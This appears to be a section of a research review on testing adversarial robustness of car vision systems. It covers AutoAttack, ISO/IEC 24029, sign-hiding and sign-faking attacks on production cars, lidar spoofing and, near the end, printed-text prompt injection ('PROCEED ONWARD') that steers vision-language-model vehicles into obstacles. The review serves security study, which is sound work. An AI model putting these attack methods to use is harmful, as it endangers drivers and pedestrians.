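AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, puts part of this advice into a fixed package of four attacks:

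- a multi-step gradient attack that adjusts its own step size and accepts any wrong label;
- a targeted version with a different loss, which still works if someone multiplies all the model's scores by the same number;
- an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary between classes;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches, keeps those that help and doesn't need a gradient.

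An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Square Attack is especially useful against gradient masking. The fixed settings stop testers from weakening the attacks by tuning them badly.

Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack. According to Talluri, robust accuracy was lower than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. Even researchers who specialised in defences therefore commonly overstated robustness.

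AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). It gives only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Talluri also cites a later attack by Guo and colleagues that was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The checklist recommends adapting attacks to unusual defences, which AutoAttack can't do because it is a fixed package.

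Thorough testing also takes a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) notes that creating one adversarial example takes dozens of passes through the network. To save time, its researchers used three of the four attacks on 2,500 test images, a quarter of the usual 10,000, and their scores came out about half a point higher than on RobustBench. With 2,500 images, a score near 70% has a sampling error of about 1.8 points either way, so two models half a point apart may be equally robust.

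### ISO/IEC 24029: the overview and the part on proofs

The ISO/IEC 24029 series contains the main international documents on testing neural networks for robustness. The overview, TR 24029-1 (ISO/IEC, 2021), is a technical report without binding requirements. It sorts the methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on a specified set of data, so that others can repeat the measurement. Formal methods prove a property for a whole range of inputs. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, such as engineers judging whether a car behaved acceptably in a field trial.

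In the overview's process, the team states its robustness goals and metrics, plans and runs the tests, analyses the results and decides whether the system is robust enough. If not, the team returns to an earlier step and may add goals, plan new tests or change the metrics. Changing a metric is sensible when a failed test shows it was badly chosen, but a team could also keep changing it until the system passes.

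TR 24029-1 also describes adversarial examples as a sign of "built-in malfunctions" in deep neural networks, which are hard to fix. An engineer could cite this wording in the dispute over ISO 26262, which covers only malfunctions, to argue that the standard applies to a network's vulnerability to an altered sign, although a general technical report does not determine what the car standard means.

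ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers formal methods. An engineer describes the network as a mathematical function, writes down the property it should have and uses software to check it. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. For a model that reads traffic signs, the property might be that a particular image of a 50 sign keeps its label as long as no pixel value changes by more than 8 steps.

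Testing every version of the image is impossible. A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 values, and if each can take 17 different levels, the number of possible images has more than 3,300 digits. Abstract interpretation, a family of formal methods, calculates with ranges instead. It starts with the full range of allowed values for each pixel and works out, layer by layer, the range in which each output must lie. If the score for "50" stays between 4.1 and 6.0 and the score for "80" never exceeds 3.9, no allowed change can make "80" score higher than "50". If the range for "80" extends to 4.5, the result may be inconclusive, because the lowest score for "50" and the highest for "80" might never occur in the same image.

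A proof of this kind is much stronger than a failed attack, but most such proofs apply only to the neighbourhood of one test image, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 warns that they don't extend to other images. Large networks are also hard to analyse, and Talluri reserves one leading verification tool for networks with fewer than a million parameters. Talluri mentions that He and colleagues found bugs in three established verifiers, so an assessor who relies on certified accuracy also needs evidence that the proof software works.

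The four properties in Spain's guidance on the AI Act (stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability) also appear in 24029-2. The standard requires a stability criterion to hold throughout a stated range of inputs, not just for a set of examples. It doesn't specify how wide that range must be for a road sign or any other object.

### The draft on statistical methods

The third part, on statistical methods, was still a draft in the version dated 8 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). BSI released the draft for comment in Britain on 2 February 2026 as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), and ISO/IEC closed the international enquiry on 28 April. The provisions described here may change in response to the comments.

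One of its main methods measures how far performance drops when conditions change, as in the definition by Zhang and colleagues discussed earlier.

The organisation must set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice. If the drop in performance is smaller than the threshold, the system counts as robust in that respect. Setting the threshold beforehand prevents the organisation from seeing a drop of 12 points and then deciding that 15 is acceptable. But it may set the threshold during development, taking the network's baseline performance into account, so it can still choose one that it expects to meet.

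The draft offers another test that counts how often the output changes when it should stay the same. It doesn't need correct labels, so it is useful for the large amounts of unlabelled video that test cars collect, but a sign reader that always shows 50 would pass.

Some of the draft's other requirements would improve a typical test of a car camera. The organisation has to describe the intended conditions of use and justify which disturbances it tests. It must test disturbances separately where possible and in meaningful combinations, such as rain at night. It should recheck the network if engineers reduce its numerical precision to fit the car's computer, and regularly after it goes into use.

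The draft is much less detailed on attacks. Its section on measuring adversarial robustness has two sentences, which say that an assessor can calculate the misclassification rate for a fixed maximum change to the input, using methods such as FGSM or PGD to create the change. It also lists mechanistic interpretability among these methods, although this is the study of a network's internal workings and not normally a way to attack it. The section doesn't specify the size of the change, how to measure it, the number of attack steps or an acceptable error rate.

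The draft also classifies adversarial robustness inconsistently. It places this property under robustness within the intended conditions of use, but lists adversarial testing as an example of the performance-drop method, whose decision rule compares data from inside those conditions with data from outside them. An assessor can work around this, but a company could use the wording as an excuse to leave out attacks.

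The draft could be read more strictly, because the threshold has to reflect existing knowledge and good practice. An assessor could argue that the choice of attack must meet the same standard, and that running only FGSM does not when stronger attacks are freely available. A company could reply that the draft itself names FGSM as a suitable method.

### How one sign reader passes and fails

An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a sign reader classifies 1,000 images, and the organisation has decided in advance to allow a drop of five percentage points. The noise and both attacks use the same maximum change per pixel.

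| Test | Correct out of 1,000 | Drop from clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 970 | – | – | – |
| Random noise | 950 | 2 points | – | Pass |
| One-step attack | 700 | 27 points | 27.8% | Fail |
| Multi-step attack | 120 | 85 points | 87.6% | Fail |

An organisation that tests only with random noise can truthfully report that the system meets its threshold, even though the same system fails under either attack.

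A higher threshold would not remove the problem. Suppose the organisation argues that attacks are harder to withstand than noise and allows a drop of 30 points for them. The sign reader then passes with the one-step attack, which has a misclassification rate of 30%, and fails with the multi-step attack, which has a rate of 88%, although the draft names both methods.

### What 3,000 successful trials prove

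Testing more random changes gives a more precise estimate of how often they cause errors. Suppose a sign reader makes no mistake in 3,000 independent random trials. If its real failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failure would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This applies only to the kind of random change tested, so trials with sensor noise would not show how often the reader fails in fog.

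The result provides no limit for an attacker who searches for a failure. The attacker needs only one change that works, however rare such changes are, and the gradient helps the attacker find it without trying the others.

In traffic-sign experiments by Sutton and colleagues, on nearly every image where an attack could flip the model's answer, none of 2,000 random changes did. From the random trials alone, a tester could have concluded with 95% confidence that each of these images had a failure rate below about 0.15% under random changes. That conclusion would probably have been correct, even though the images were easy to attack.

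The draft includes more efficient methods for estimating rare failures, which steer the simulation towards inputs where an error is more likely and may find failures that ordinary random sampling would miss. But the pass mark is still a probability, and an extremely low probability of random failure gives little assurance if someone can cause the failure on purpose.

### Current scores on general images

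Most comparable scores come from datasets of everyday photographs. CIFAR-10 contains images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including cars and lorries, while CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes. ImageNet's photographs are larger and more varied. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared networks designed or trained to resist attack. The budgets in the table limit the change to each pixel value, and all robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack.

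| Image collection | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 82–94% | 27–64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 79–95% (doubtful) | 16–54% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 50–84% | 26–64% |

The clean accuracy range for CIFAR-100 is doubtful because its upper end exceeds the ordinary reference model's 92.12%. *VanillaBench* also reports that robust models matched or beat the reference in only one test, which used CIFAR-10 and a different type of budget.

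The CIFAR-10 range does not include the best models. Talluri lists a robust accuracy of 70.69% at the same budget for a network that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks fifth on RobustBench, behind a leading model from Bartoldson and colleagues. The best robust accuracy is therefore at least 70.69%.

MeanSparse Swin-L, a strong ImageNet model in *VanillaBench*, has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%. AutoAttack makes about one in five of its correct answers wrong (16.68 out of 78.80) without moving any pixel value by more than 4 steps. This robust accuracy is impressive for such a difficult test, but it would be poor for a device that drivers rely on.

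At this budget, the five-point limit in the invented example would exclude every network in the CIFAR-10 group. The lowest clean accuracy in the group is 82% and the highest robust accuracy is 64%, so every network loses at least 18 points. A committee could allow a larger drop or a smaller budget, but it should then explain why the weaker requirement is safe enough for the product.

### How the budget changes the score

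Robust accuracy means little without the attack budget, which is the most an attack may change each pixel value. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives AutoAttack results on CIFAR-100 for a small type of network at several budgets. When trained against a ten-step attack, the network had a robust accuracy of 23.8% at 8/255, 15.6% at 12/255, 10.9% at 16/255 and 4.1% at 32/255. Random guessing among the 100 classes would give 1%. Even the largest of these budgets allows each pixel value to change by only about an eighth of the full brightness range.

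Scores also depend on how the change to the image is measured. A limit per pixel allows a faint change everywhere. A limit on the sum of all changes lets an attacker alter a few pixels strongly, which is somewhat more like a sticker. In Talluri's tests of ten CIFAR-10 models, networks trained to resist attacks under the first type of limit were consistently weakest against attacks under the second. The worst result across the types of limit was on average 23.5 points below the usual score.

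That figure needs some caution because it comes from a single independent researcher, whose summary uses the same number for a different gap. But a larger study points in the same direction. Dai and colleagues, whose work Talluri cites, tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Under the worst combination, the models did worse than random guessing.

A carmaker could truthfully advertise a sign reader's 70% robust accuracy without mentioning that an attacker who changes fewer pixels but alters each one more can fool it much more often. The test report therefore has to state the type of limit on the attacker's changes as well as its size.

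### Sign classifiers

*VanillaBench* has no traffic sign images, so it doesn't compare sign classifiers. Sutton and colleagues attacked small networks that distinguished only two types of sign, so their results don't provide a score for a classifier for the full range of signs at a perturbation budget such as 8/255 either.

Researchers can check natural robustness more systematically with synthetic signs. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) provides 105,500 images, 500 for each of 211 German sign types. A neural network trained on more than 200 worn signs added dirt, scratches and fading, and a simulator added the lighting, shadows and camera effects. The dirt patterns include rectangles that represent the remains of old stickers. Like the football supporter's sticker in the earlier discussion of the AI Act, these rectangles are not intended to mislead a classifier.

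Tests with the dataset show that a standard benchmark can hide a classifier's weakness. A classifier trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a widely used collection of real sign images, scored 99.9% on that benchmark but 89.4% or 87.4% on the synthetic images, depending on the rendering method. Classifiers trained on synthetic images scored about 98% on the real signs. The first classifier had apparently learned to handle the benchmark's images better than signs in general, although unrealistic features of the simulation may have caused some of its errors.

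Sielemann and colleagues then tested another network, also trained on the real signs, at three levels of motion blur. They used a series of statistical tests to establish, with a chosen confidence, the network's level of correct performance. This level was 0.90 without blur, 0.88 with moderate blur and 0.84 with strong blur. With an allowed drop of 0.05, the network would pass with moderate blur but fail with strong blur, so the organisation would have to decide how much blur its cars must handle.

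The simulation also records which pixels belong to the sign, so it can show how much a network relies on the sign rather than the background. According to a method that estimates each pixel's influence, the sign contained 74% of the evidence supporting the network's answer without blur, but only 58% with strong blur, so the network was relying more on the background. This could cause errors when the background changes, and a driver who sees a correct speed limit on the dashboard would not notice it.

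In a simulator, testers can change one condition and keep everything else the same, which is difficult on a real road. But Sielemann and colleagues caution that test data must meet higher standards than training data, because testers have to know how an effect in the simulation relates to the same effect in reality. For instance, their images don't reproduce how real signs reflect headlights, so they are a weak basis for predicting performance at night.

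An assessor could use the same kind of simulator for a test closer to an attack, searching for the combination of sun position, viewing angle and blur that causes the most errors instead of choosing these settings at random. If the network fails under a plausible combination, the same failure may also occur by chance on the road. Wang, Ai and colleagues describe related research on "semantic" attacks, which change features such as brightness, contrast and rotation instead of individual pixels.

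### Road-object detectors

Detectors are harder to score because their output includes a location. Testers normally count a detection as correct if its box overlaps the real object enough, then combine the results for different objects and confidence levels into the mean average precision. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 names this type of metric but leaves its description out of scope. Its formulas are mainly for classification and for predicting numbers.

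An attack can hide a real object, create a false one, shift a bounding box or change a label. A fall in mean average precision does not show which of these happened. If an attack makes the detector miss one stop sign in a thousand images full of correctly detected cars, the score may hardly change, even though that miss could be the only result that matters for a car approaching the sign.

The detection rates from the simulator experiment on stop signs avoid part of this problem because they concern a single sign at a stated distance. But they come from printed signs, so they are not comparable with AutoAttack results at a fixed pixel budget. General image scores cannot provide the missing comparison, because a classifier receives one image with one main object, while a detector has to find several objects of different sizes, some only a few pixels wide.

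### Do small pixel changes matter on the road?

A person standing beside a road cannot make a separate faint change to every pixel in a moving car's camera image. An attacker with access to the camera's data connection could, but would usually have no reason to keep the change faint, because replacing the whole image would be simpler. An exception is a roadside camera whose video also appears on an operator's screen. There, a faint change might stop the software from detecting a stranded car without making the operator suspect tampering.

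Small pixel budgets therefore describe most attacks on roads poorly, and they also exclude many natural changes. For example, rotating a sign by a few degrees can change pixels at its edges from white to red, which exceeds a budget of 8/255 even though the sign remains legible. Wang, Ai and colleagues cite a proposal by Huang and colleagues that testers with limited resources should focus on changes that matter in specific risk scenarios, such as rotation, scaling, cropping and tilting, instead of trying to verify robustness to every small perturbation.

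A digital test is repeatable and doesn't need a test track, so a team can run it after every update. If robust accuracy falls from 50% to 20% after retraining, the team has a reason to investigate before release, even if nobody knows how the change would affect the car's behaviour. The test can also help a carmaker compare similar networks from two suppliers, if both are tested with the same attack and attack budget.

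The results do not directly measure road safety. They may overstate the risk, because the rest of the car may correct a network's errors, or understate it, because a sticker changes the image more than a small pixel budget allows. To find out how a car would respond, testers have to put an altered object in front of a camera, preferably one in a moving car.

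## Do physical attacks work on real vehicles?

Researchers have used printed patterns to make production cars miss a stop sign and display speed limits that did not exist. But most published attacks failed when another group tried them on several production cars. Attacks that make a false sign appear have so far worked better than attacks that hide a real one, perhaps partly because of how cars store detected signs in memory. For lane keeping and obstacle detection, the tests described below mostly used simulators and small robot vehicles.

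### From a research model to a production car

In an early experiment, Eykholt and colleagues put graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign and made a neural network classify it as a speed limit sign. Pavlitska and colleagues explain in their survey of attacks on signs that the team looked for a pattern that still worked in photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. The team also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. They tested the altered signs first in a laboratory and then from a moving car. But the network was a small research model with four layers, so the experiment did not show how a carmaker's system would respond.

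Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, reported what they believed was the first successful attack of this kind on a production car. The group, from Harman International's automotive security unit, knew nothing about the network inside the car, so it designed about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs to fool its own classifiers. It displayed the signs on a television screen and photographed them at various angles from 7 to 15 m away. Using a different classifier as a substitute for the car's network, the group kept about 100 signs that fooled this classifier from more than 90% of the positions where it correctly classified the original. The group then manually chose which of these to print.

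The car drove laps of a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h while the group recorded the sign reader's output from the car's data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The group had already discarded most of its designs, so 40% is not the success rate of a typical adversarial sign. But an attacker can be just as selective and needs only one sign that works.

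The figure also depends on what counts as success. If the car showed no speed limit, Morgulis and colleagues counted the attack as a failure, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response. A team testing attacks meant to hide signs would have counted it as a success. Some signs unexpectedly made the sign reader freeze for about a minute, and Morgulis and colleagues counted those as successes.

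### Three published attacks on four cars

A test of one car on one track could not show whether such attacks work on cars in general. Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years and tested those. They list five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested.

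One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which made five functions to attack. The group used three published hiding attacks, RP2 (from Eykholt and colleagues), SIB and FTE. It prepared each attack on two research detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and ran each of the 30 combinations (5 functions × 3 attacks × 2 detectors) three times. No code was available for the attacks, so the group rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. On research models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB performed better.

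The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car approached the sign at 5 mph from about 50 m away. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display a stop sign before reaching it, or a speed limit sign while passing it. The cars displayed every unaltered sign correctly.

| Car | Sign | Attacks that worked | Did the car remember a sign for 60 seconds? |
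|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. The original papers had reported that their attacks transferred to other models 51.6% of the time on average. The rates reported for individual attacks were also poor predictors of which would work on a car. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had fooled an unnamed commercial vehicle with it, but it failed on all four cars. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but one version of it hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs, as did one version of SIB.

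The average of 6.67% applies to an attacker who picks a car and a pattern at random. Someone who wants to fool Car 2 could rent the same model, as the researchers did, and try the six patterns until one works, which would take at most five attempts. None of the patterns would have worked on the other three cars.

### What the sample can represent

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. They added up the sales of all five candidate brands, including the one they did not test. If that brand was Toyota, the other four account for only about 19%. They also assume that one model represents its whole brand, although a manufacturer may use different cameras and software in different models.

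Three runs per combination are too few to establish a precise success rate. An attack that works half the time would succeed in all three runs one time in eight, so "every time" for Car 2 may be an overstatement. Such an attack would fail in all three runs equally often, which could explain a few of the 28 combinations without a success, but hardly all of them. More runs would have been difficult because three runs already took over two hours per car and the light changes during the day.

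The low speed on the rooftop probably made hiding a sign harder, because the sign reader had more time to detect it. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. A faster car would also get blurrier images, which could affect either the pattern or the sign, so the same attacks might do better or worse on a road.

Map data probably did not help the cars, because no map contains a temporary sign on a parking structure. The group also searched the websites and manuals of the 13 brands that offer sign reading and found no indication for 12 of them that the car combines the camera with another source.

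The experiment did not cover night, rain, newer attacks, or attacks that turn one speed limit into another, such as the 50 sign that a car reads as 80 in the earlier example. A car that remembers signs may keep either its first or its latest reading, depending on its software. The attack has to work from far away if the car keeps the first reading, and close to the sign if it keeps the latest.

### How cars remember a sign

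Wang and colleagues tested the cars' memory of signs by parking each car, holding up a sign for one or three seconds and then hiding it. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving the car past the place where the sign had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, long after an ordinary tracker would have dropped it.

The group calls this design spatial memorization because the car keeps a sign in memory until it passes the sign's position, however long that takes. The design suits speed limit displays, since a new limit does not apply until the car passes the sign. All three cars that read speed limits showed the new limit only when they were halfway past the sign.

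As explained earlier, a hiding attack on such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could store the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. If there are n such moments and an attack succeeds at each one with probability p, independently of the others, the general formulas are:

chance that a real sign stays hidden = pⁿ

chance that a false sign registers = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

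| Success at each moment (p) | Number of moments (n) | Real sign stays hidden | False sign registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 20 | 12% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 10% | 20 | Practically never | 88% |

If a car has 20 chances to detect a sign as it approaches, an attack would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time at each one to hide the sign in 90% of approaches. An attack that makes a false sign appear can fail at most of those chances and still put the sign on the dashboard in most approaches.

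Assuming independence exaggerates this contrast. Successive camera frames look almost the same, so a pattern that fools the network in one will probably fool it in the next. If an attack always succeeded at every moment or at none, both kinds would succeed with probability p, and the memory would make no difference. Real cars presumably fall somewhere between this case and independence.

Memory also cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on the rooftop. All six attacks on Car 1 failed even though it had no lasting memory, and the only car that any attack fooled did have lasting memory. Wang and colleagues present memory as only one possible major factor. The manufacturers may also have tuned their networks differently for different signs, but outsiders cannot check this in a closed system.

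### Earlier success rates, recalculated

Most earlier studies reported the share of frames in which an attack worked, averaged over the approach. Suppose an attack always works in the farther half of the approach and never in the nearer half, for an average of 50%. If the car remembers the signs it has detected, an attack meant to hide a sign always fails, because the car detects the sign in the nearer half. An attack meant to make a fake sign appear always succeeds, because the car remembers detecting it in the farther half.

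Wang and colleagues developed two metrics that take this into account, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. They divide the approach into k sections and measure the attack's success rate in each, from f₁ to fₖ. The number of moments at which the car could store the sign is

n = d ÷ (v × t)

where d is the distance at which the detector normally finds the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time the car needs to store it. The metrics are then

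SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)^(n/k)

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₖ)]^(n/k)

If the success rate is the same in every section, these become the two simpler formulas above. The group applied SysHA to printed stop signs it had filmed outdoors at distances of up to 30 m. It tested each attack on the research model the attack was designed for and on six others.

| Attack | Own model: average over frames | Own model: SysHA | Other models: average over frames | Other models: SysHA |
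|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 worked in almost every frame beyond 20 m, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m. A detector would therefore usually find the sign in time, even though the attack worked in more than half of all frames. These results make it hard to argue that RP2 or FTE can hide a stop sign from a car that remembers the signs it has detected, even if the attacker knows the network.

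The choice of metric also reverses the ranking of SIB's hiding and appearing versions. On SIB's own model, the hiding version worked in about three times as many frames, but with memory included, the appearing version succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding version 45.1%. On other models, the figures were 64.2% and 12.4%. SIB's inventors also devised a pattern to make false signs work at more distances. It raised the frame average by 22 percentage points, but SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern almost always worked at some point anyway.

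These results depend heavily on t. The group knew only that t was at most one second, so it averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. At 30 mph and a distance of 30 m, a car gets about 2 to 45 chances to store the sign, depending on t. The formula then gives RP2 a success rate of about 15% on its own model if storing takes one second, but only about 2% if it takes half a second. SysHA and SysAA are therefore better for comparing attacks than for predicting how often a particular car will fail.

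### False signs on two production cars

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an appearing attack on production cars. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to create posters that a sign reader should mistake for a particular sign. It repeatedly adjusts the image to make a detector more confident that the sign is present, while avoiding features that people would recognise, such as the word "STOP".

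The group printed posters 60 cm wide. One imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another a warning about children crossing. The group placed the posters either straight ahead or off to the side and drove two cars from leading brands past them, ten times per scenario for each car. After each run, they moved the car away to clear its memory. A person in the back seat checked whether the sign appeared on the car's display, and it did in 97% of the runs.

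The gap between this 97% and the 6.67% from the rooftop suggests that false signs have a large advantage, as the memory formulas predict. But the two experiments used different methods, signs and numbers of cars, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from memory. DiffSign also transferred unusually well between research models, working in an average of 82.7% of digital test images across eight detectors, compared with 17.0% for the appearing version of SIB.

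The people in the car saw a wrong symbol on the dashboard, but Ma and colleagues do not report that either car braked because of it. They tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where a vehicle stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs but never for the older appearing attacks. It detected the SIB poster only at short range, too late to affect its decision. A single detection may therefore be enough to display a symbol but not to cause braking, because the car has to detect a false stop sign while it still has time to respond.

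An attacker could also put up a counterfeit 5 km/h sign without machine learning, but people are less likely to recognise what a DiffSign poster does. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, so many passers-by might still find the poster odd, even if they did not connect it with a car's speed display.

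### Damage that looks like wear

The posters and stickers described so far are visibly added objects. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead presents attacks that look like rust, cracks, dirt and peeling paint. The method, AdvWT, starts with an image generator trained on 2,272 photographs of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. The generator learns to add realistic damage to an undamaged sign, and a string of numbers controls what the damage looks like.

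The attack then searches for damage that causes an error. In each of up to 15 rounds, it generates 30 variations, runs them through the sign classifier and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence the most. The permitted change grows each round, and the search ends when the classifier is wrong. The attacker needs to see the classifier's confidence scores but not its internal structure.

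Across eight types of network, the attack succeeded on average in 91% of cases on one set of signs and 93% on another. Against networks that the group had not used in the search, average success rates were 45% to 64% on the first set and 28% to 41% on the second. On a five-point realism scale, 32 people gave the altered signs an average of 3.66, compared with 4.17 for real signs and about 2 for attacks with lasers or shadows.

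In a small physical test, the group printed clean and altered 50 signs and photographed them with a phone indoors and outdoors. A classifier misread some of the altered signs, but the group did not test a car.

A success rate above 90% is compatible with natural damage that very rarely causes an error, because the search generated up to 450 kinds of damage per sign and needed only one that worked. If each of 450 kinds had an independent 0.5% chance of fooling the classifier, the search would succeed about 90% of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, since the real search was more purposeful. But reports on this work can easily give the impression that ordinary wear often fools sign readers. Awan (2026), in *SeoulTech develops AI framework to assess vision-system robustness*, writes that the work demonstrates how naturally occurring damage can cause misclassification, and Irshad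 and colleagues describe the changes as ones that "emerge passively over time".

AdvWT tests only whether some realistic-looking damage can fool the network. To measure the risk from wear, researchers would have to photograph a representative sample of damaged signs and count the errors.

An attacker could reproduce such damage with paint and sandpaper, which would make the legal distinction between errors and attacks harder to apply. An inspector can usually tell that somebody put a patterned sticker on a sign, but may be unable to tell whether scratches and fading are deliberate. The inspector then can't determine whether the damage falls under paragraph 4 of the AI Act's Article 15, which covers errors, or paragraph 5, which covers attacks. A manufacturer faces the same uncertainty when deciding whether its safety engineers or its security team should investigate.

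### Lane keeping and obstacle detection

An attack on lane keeping could be more dangerous than one on a sign reader, because lane keeping steers the car directly. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), Sato and colleagues showed that patterns on the road surface can make automated lane centring leave the lane before a driver has time to react. The Chinese company Tencent had earlier tested a Tesla. According to Morgulis and colleagues, the car could miss a lane marking that the researchers had heavily blurred, and certain stickers on the road could make it detect a false lane. At the time, Tencent had not yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving conditions.

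Some newer driving systems use a single network to turn camera images into a planned path or steering commands. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested adversarial patches on such planners with NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives. On one recording, a patch raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3%. For one of them, the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The main danger was a frontal collision, since the patch did not make any of the planners leave the road or drive the wrong way.

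An attack can aim to steer a vehicle rather than crash it. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attackers did this by switching between several patterns. They designed the patterns for simulated driving, then showed them to a physical test vehicle on a phone screen in front of its camera. The vehicle's steering followed the patterns, and it completed the attackers' whole sequence in both test environments. The patterns also worked on two other driving models in the simulator, which completed the sequence in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the route.

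The NAVSIM test shows how a planner responds to recorded scenes, and the phone-screen test shows that an attack can still work when captured by a real camera. Neither test includes the separate emergency braking system that a production car may have.

### Attacks on cameras and lidar

Attackers can also interfere with a sensor without putting a pattern in front of it. *AD²* (2026) describes an attack called Poltergeist that uses sound to disturb the motion sensors in a camera's image stabiliser. The stabiliser then corrects for movements that did not happen and blurs the image. Another attack sends electromagnetic signals into the camera's circuits and produces coloured strips in the image before it reaches the computer.

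Lidar measures how long a laser pulse takes to return and calculates the distance as half that delay times the speed of light. An attacker can try to send a false pulse at the right moment. If it arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fired, the sensor registers an object about 15 m away. This attack is much harder than printing a poster because it requires a laser and precise timing.

A printed picture of a pedestrian does not work on lidar as it does on a camera, because the laser measures only a flat board. In a car that combines the two sensors, an attacker who fools either one can hide an obstacle if the software brakes only when both detect it, or cause false braking if one detection is enough.

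Wang and colleagues mention several earlier studies of attacks that spoof or jam cameras, lidar and radar, but they tested none of these attacks. The success rates above for production cars all come from tests of sign reading, so they don't apply to lidar or to multi-sensor obstacle detection.

### Vehicles driven by vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given an image of the road, it might answer "keep going straight", which other software in the vehicle converts into steering and speed. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested this setup on two small robot vehicles. The researchers put adversarial patches on a stop sign and on a stationary vehicle. One robot drove past the stop sign, and the other crashed into the vehicle.

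Because these models can read text in a scene, an attacker can also use written instructions. In *CHAI* (2025), a small robot car should have stopped because another robot was in its path. When the researchers attached a printed sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" to the other robot, the model output a command to continue, even though its written answer mentioned a possible collision.

The model had recognised the obstacle, so a test of its perception alone would have shown no fault. A perturbation budget doesn't help either, because the sign is clearly legible and the attack depends on the meaning of its text. The attack is closer to a false instruction than to the patterns that make a sign classifier misread a sign.

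A vehicle cannot ignore all text, since road signs contain instructions too. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows models misjudging which text to follow in edited street photographs. In one case, a model mistook an advertisement for a command and chose to turn right. In another, the user asked it to drive forward, and it did so despite a "Road Closed" sign.

The test vehicles are very different from production cars. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, a small ground vehicle sends its camera images to a server, which runs the model and controls the vehicle remotely. The six models tested include GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, both from 2024, and newer models may respond differently to the same signs.

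Researchers are also trying out language models in traffic management, where a misleading input could affect many vehicles at once. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) reviews 35 studies of language models in urban mobility, many of them about predicting or managing traffic. Only one of the studies included even a partial assessment of vulnerabilities. The review covered research papers, not systems in operation, so it may have missed assessments done by road authorities.

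### From experiments to public roads

In the physical experiments described above, researchers made and placed the patterns themselves. The results show what an attack can do under test conditions. They are not evidence that anyone has used one maliciously on a public road, and they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

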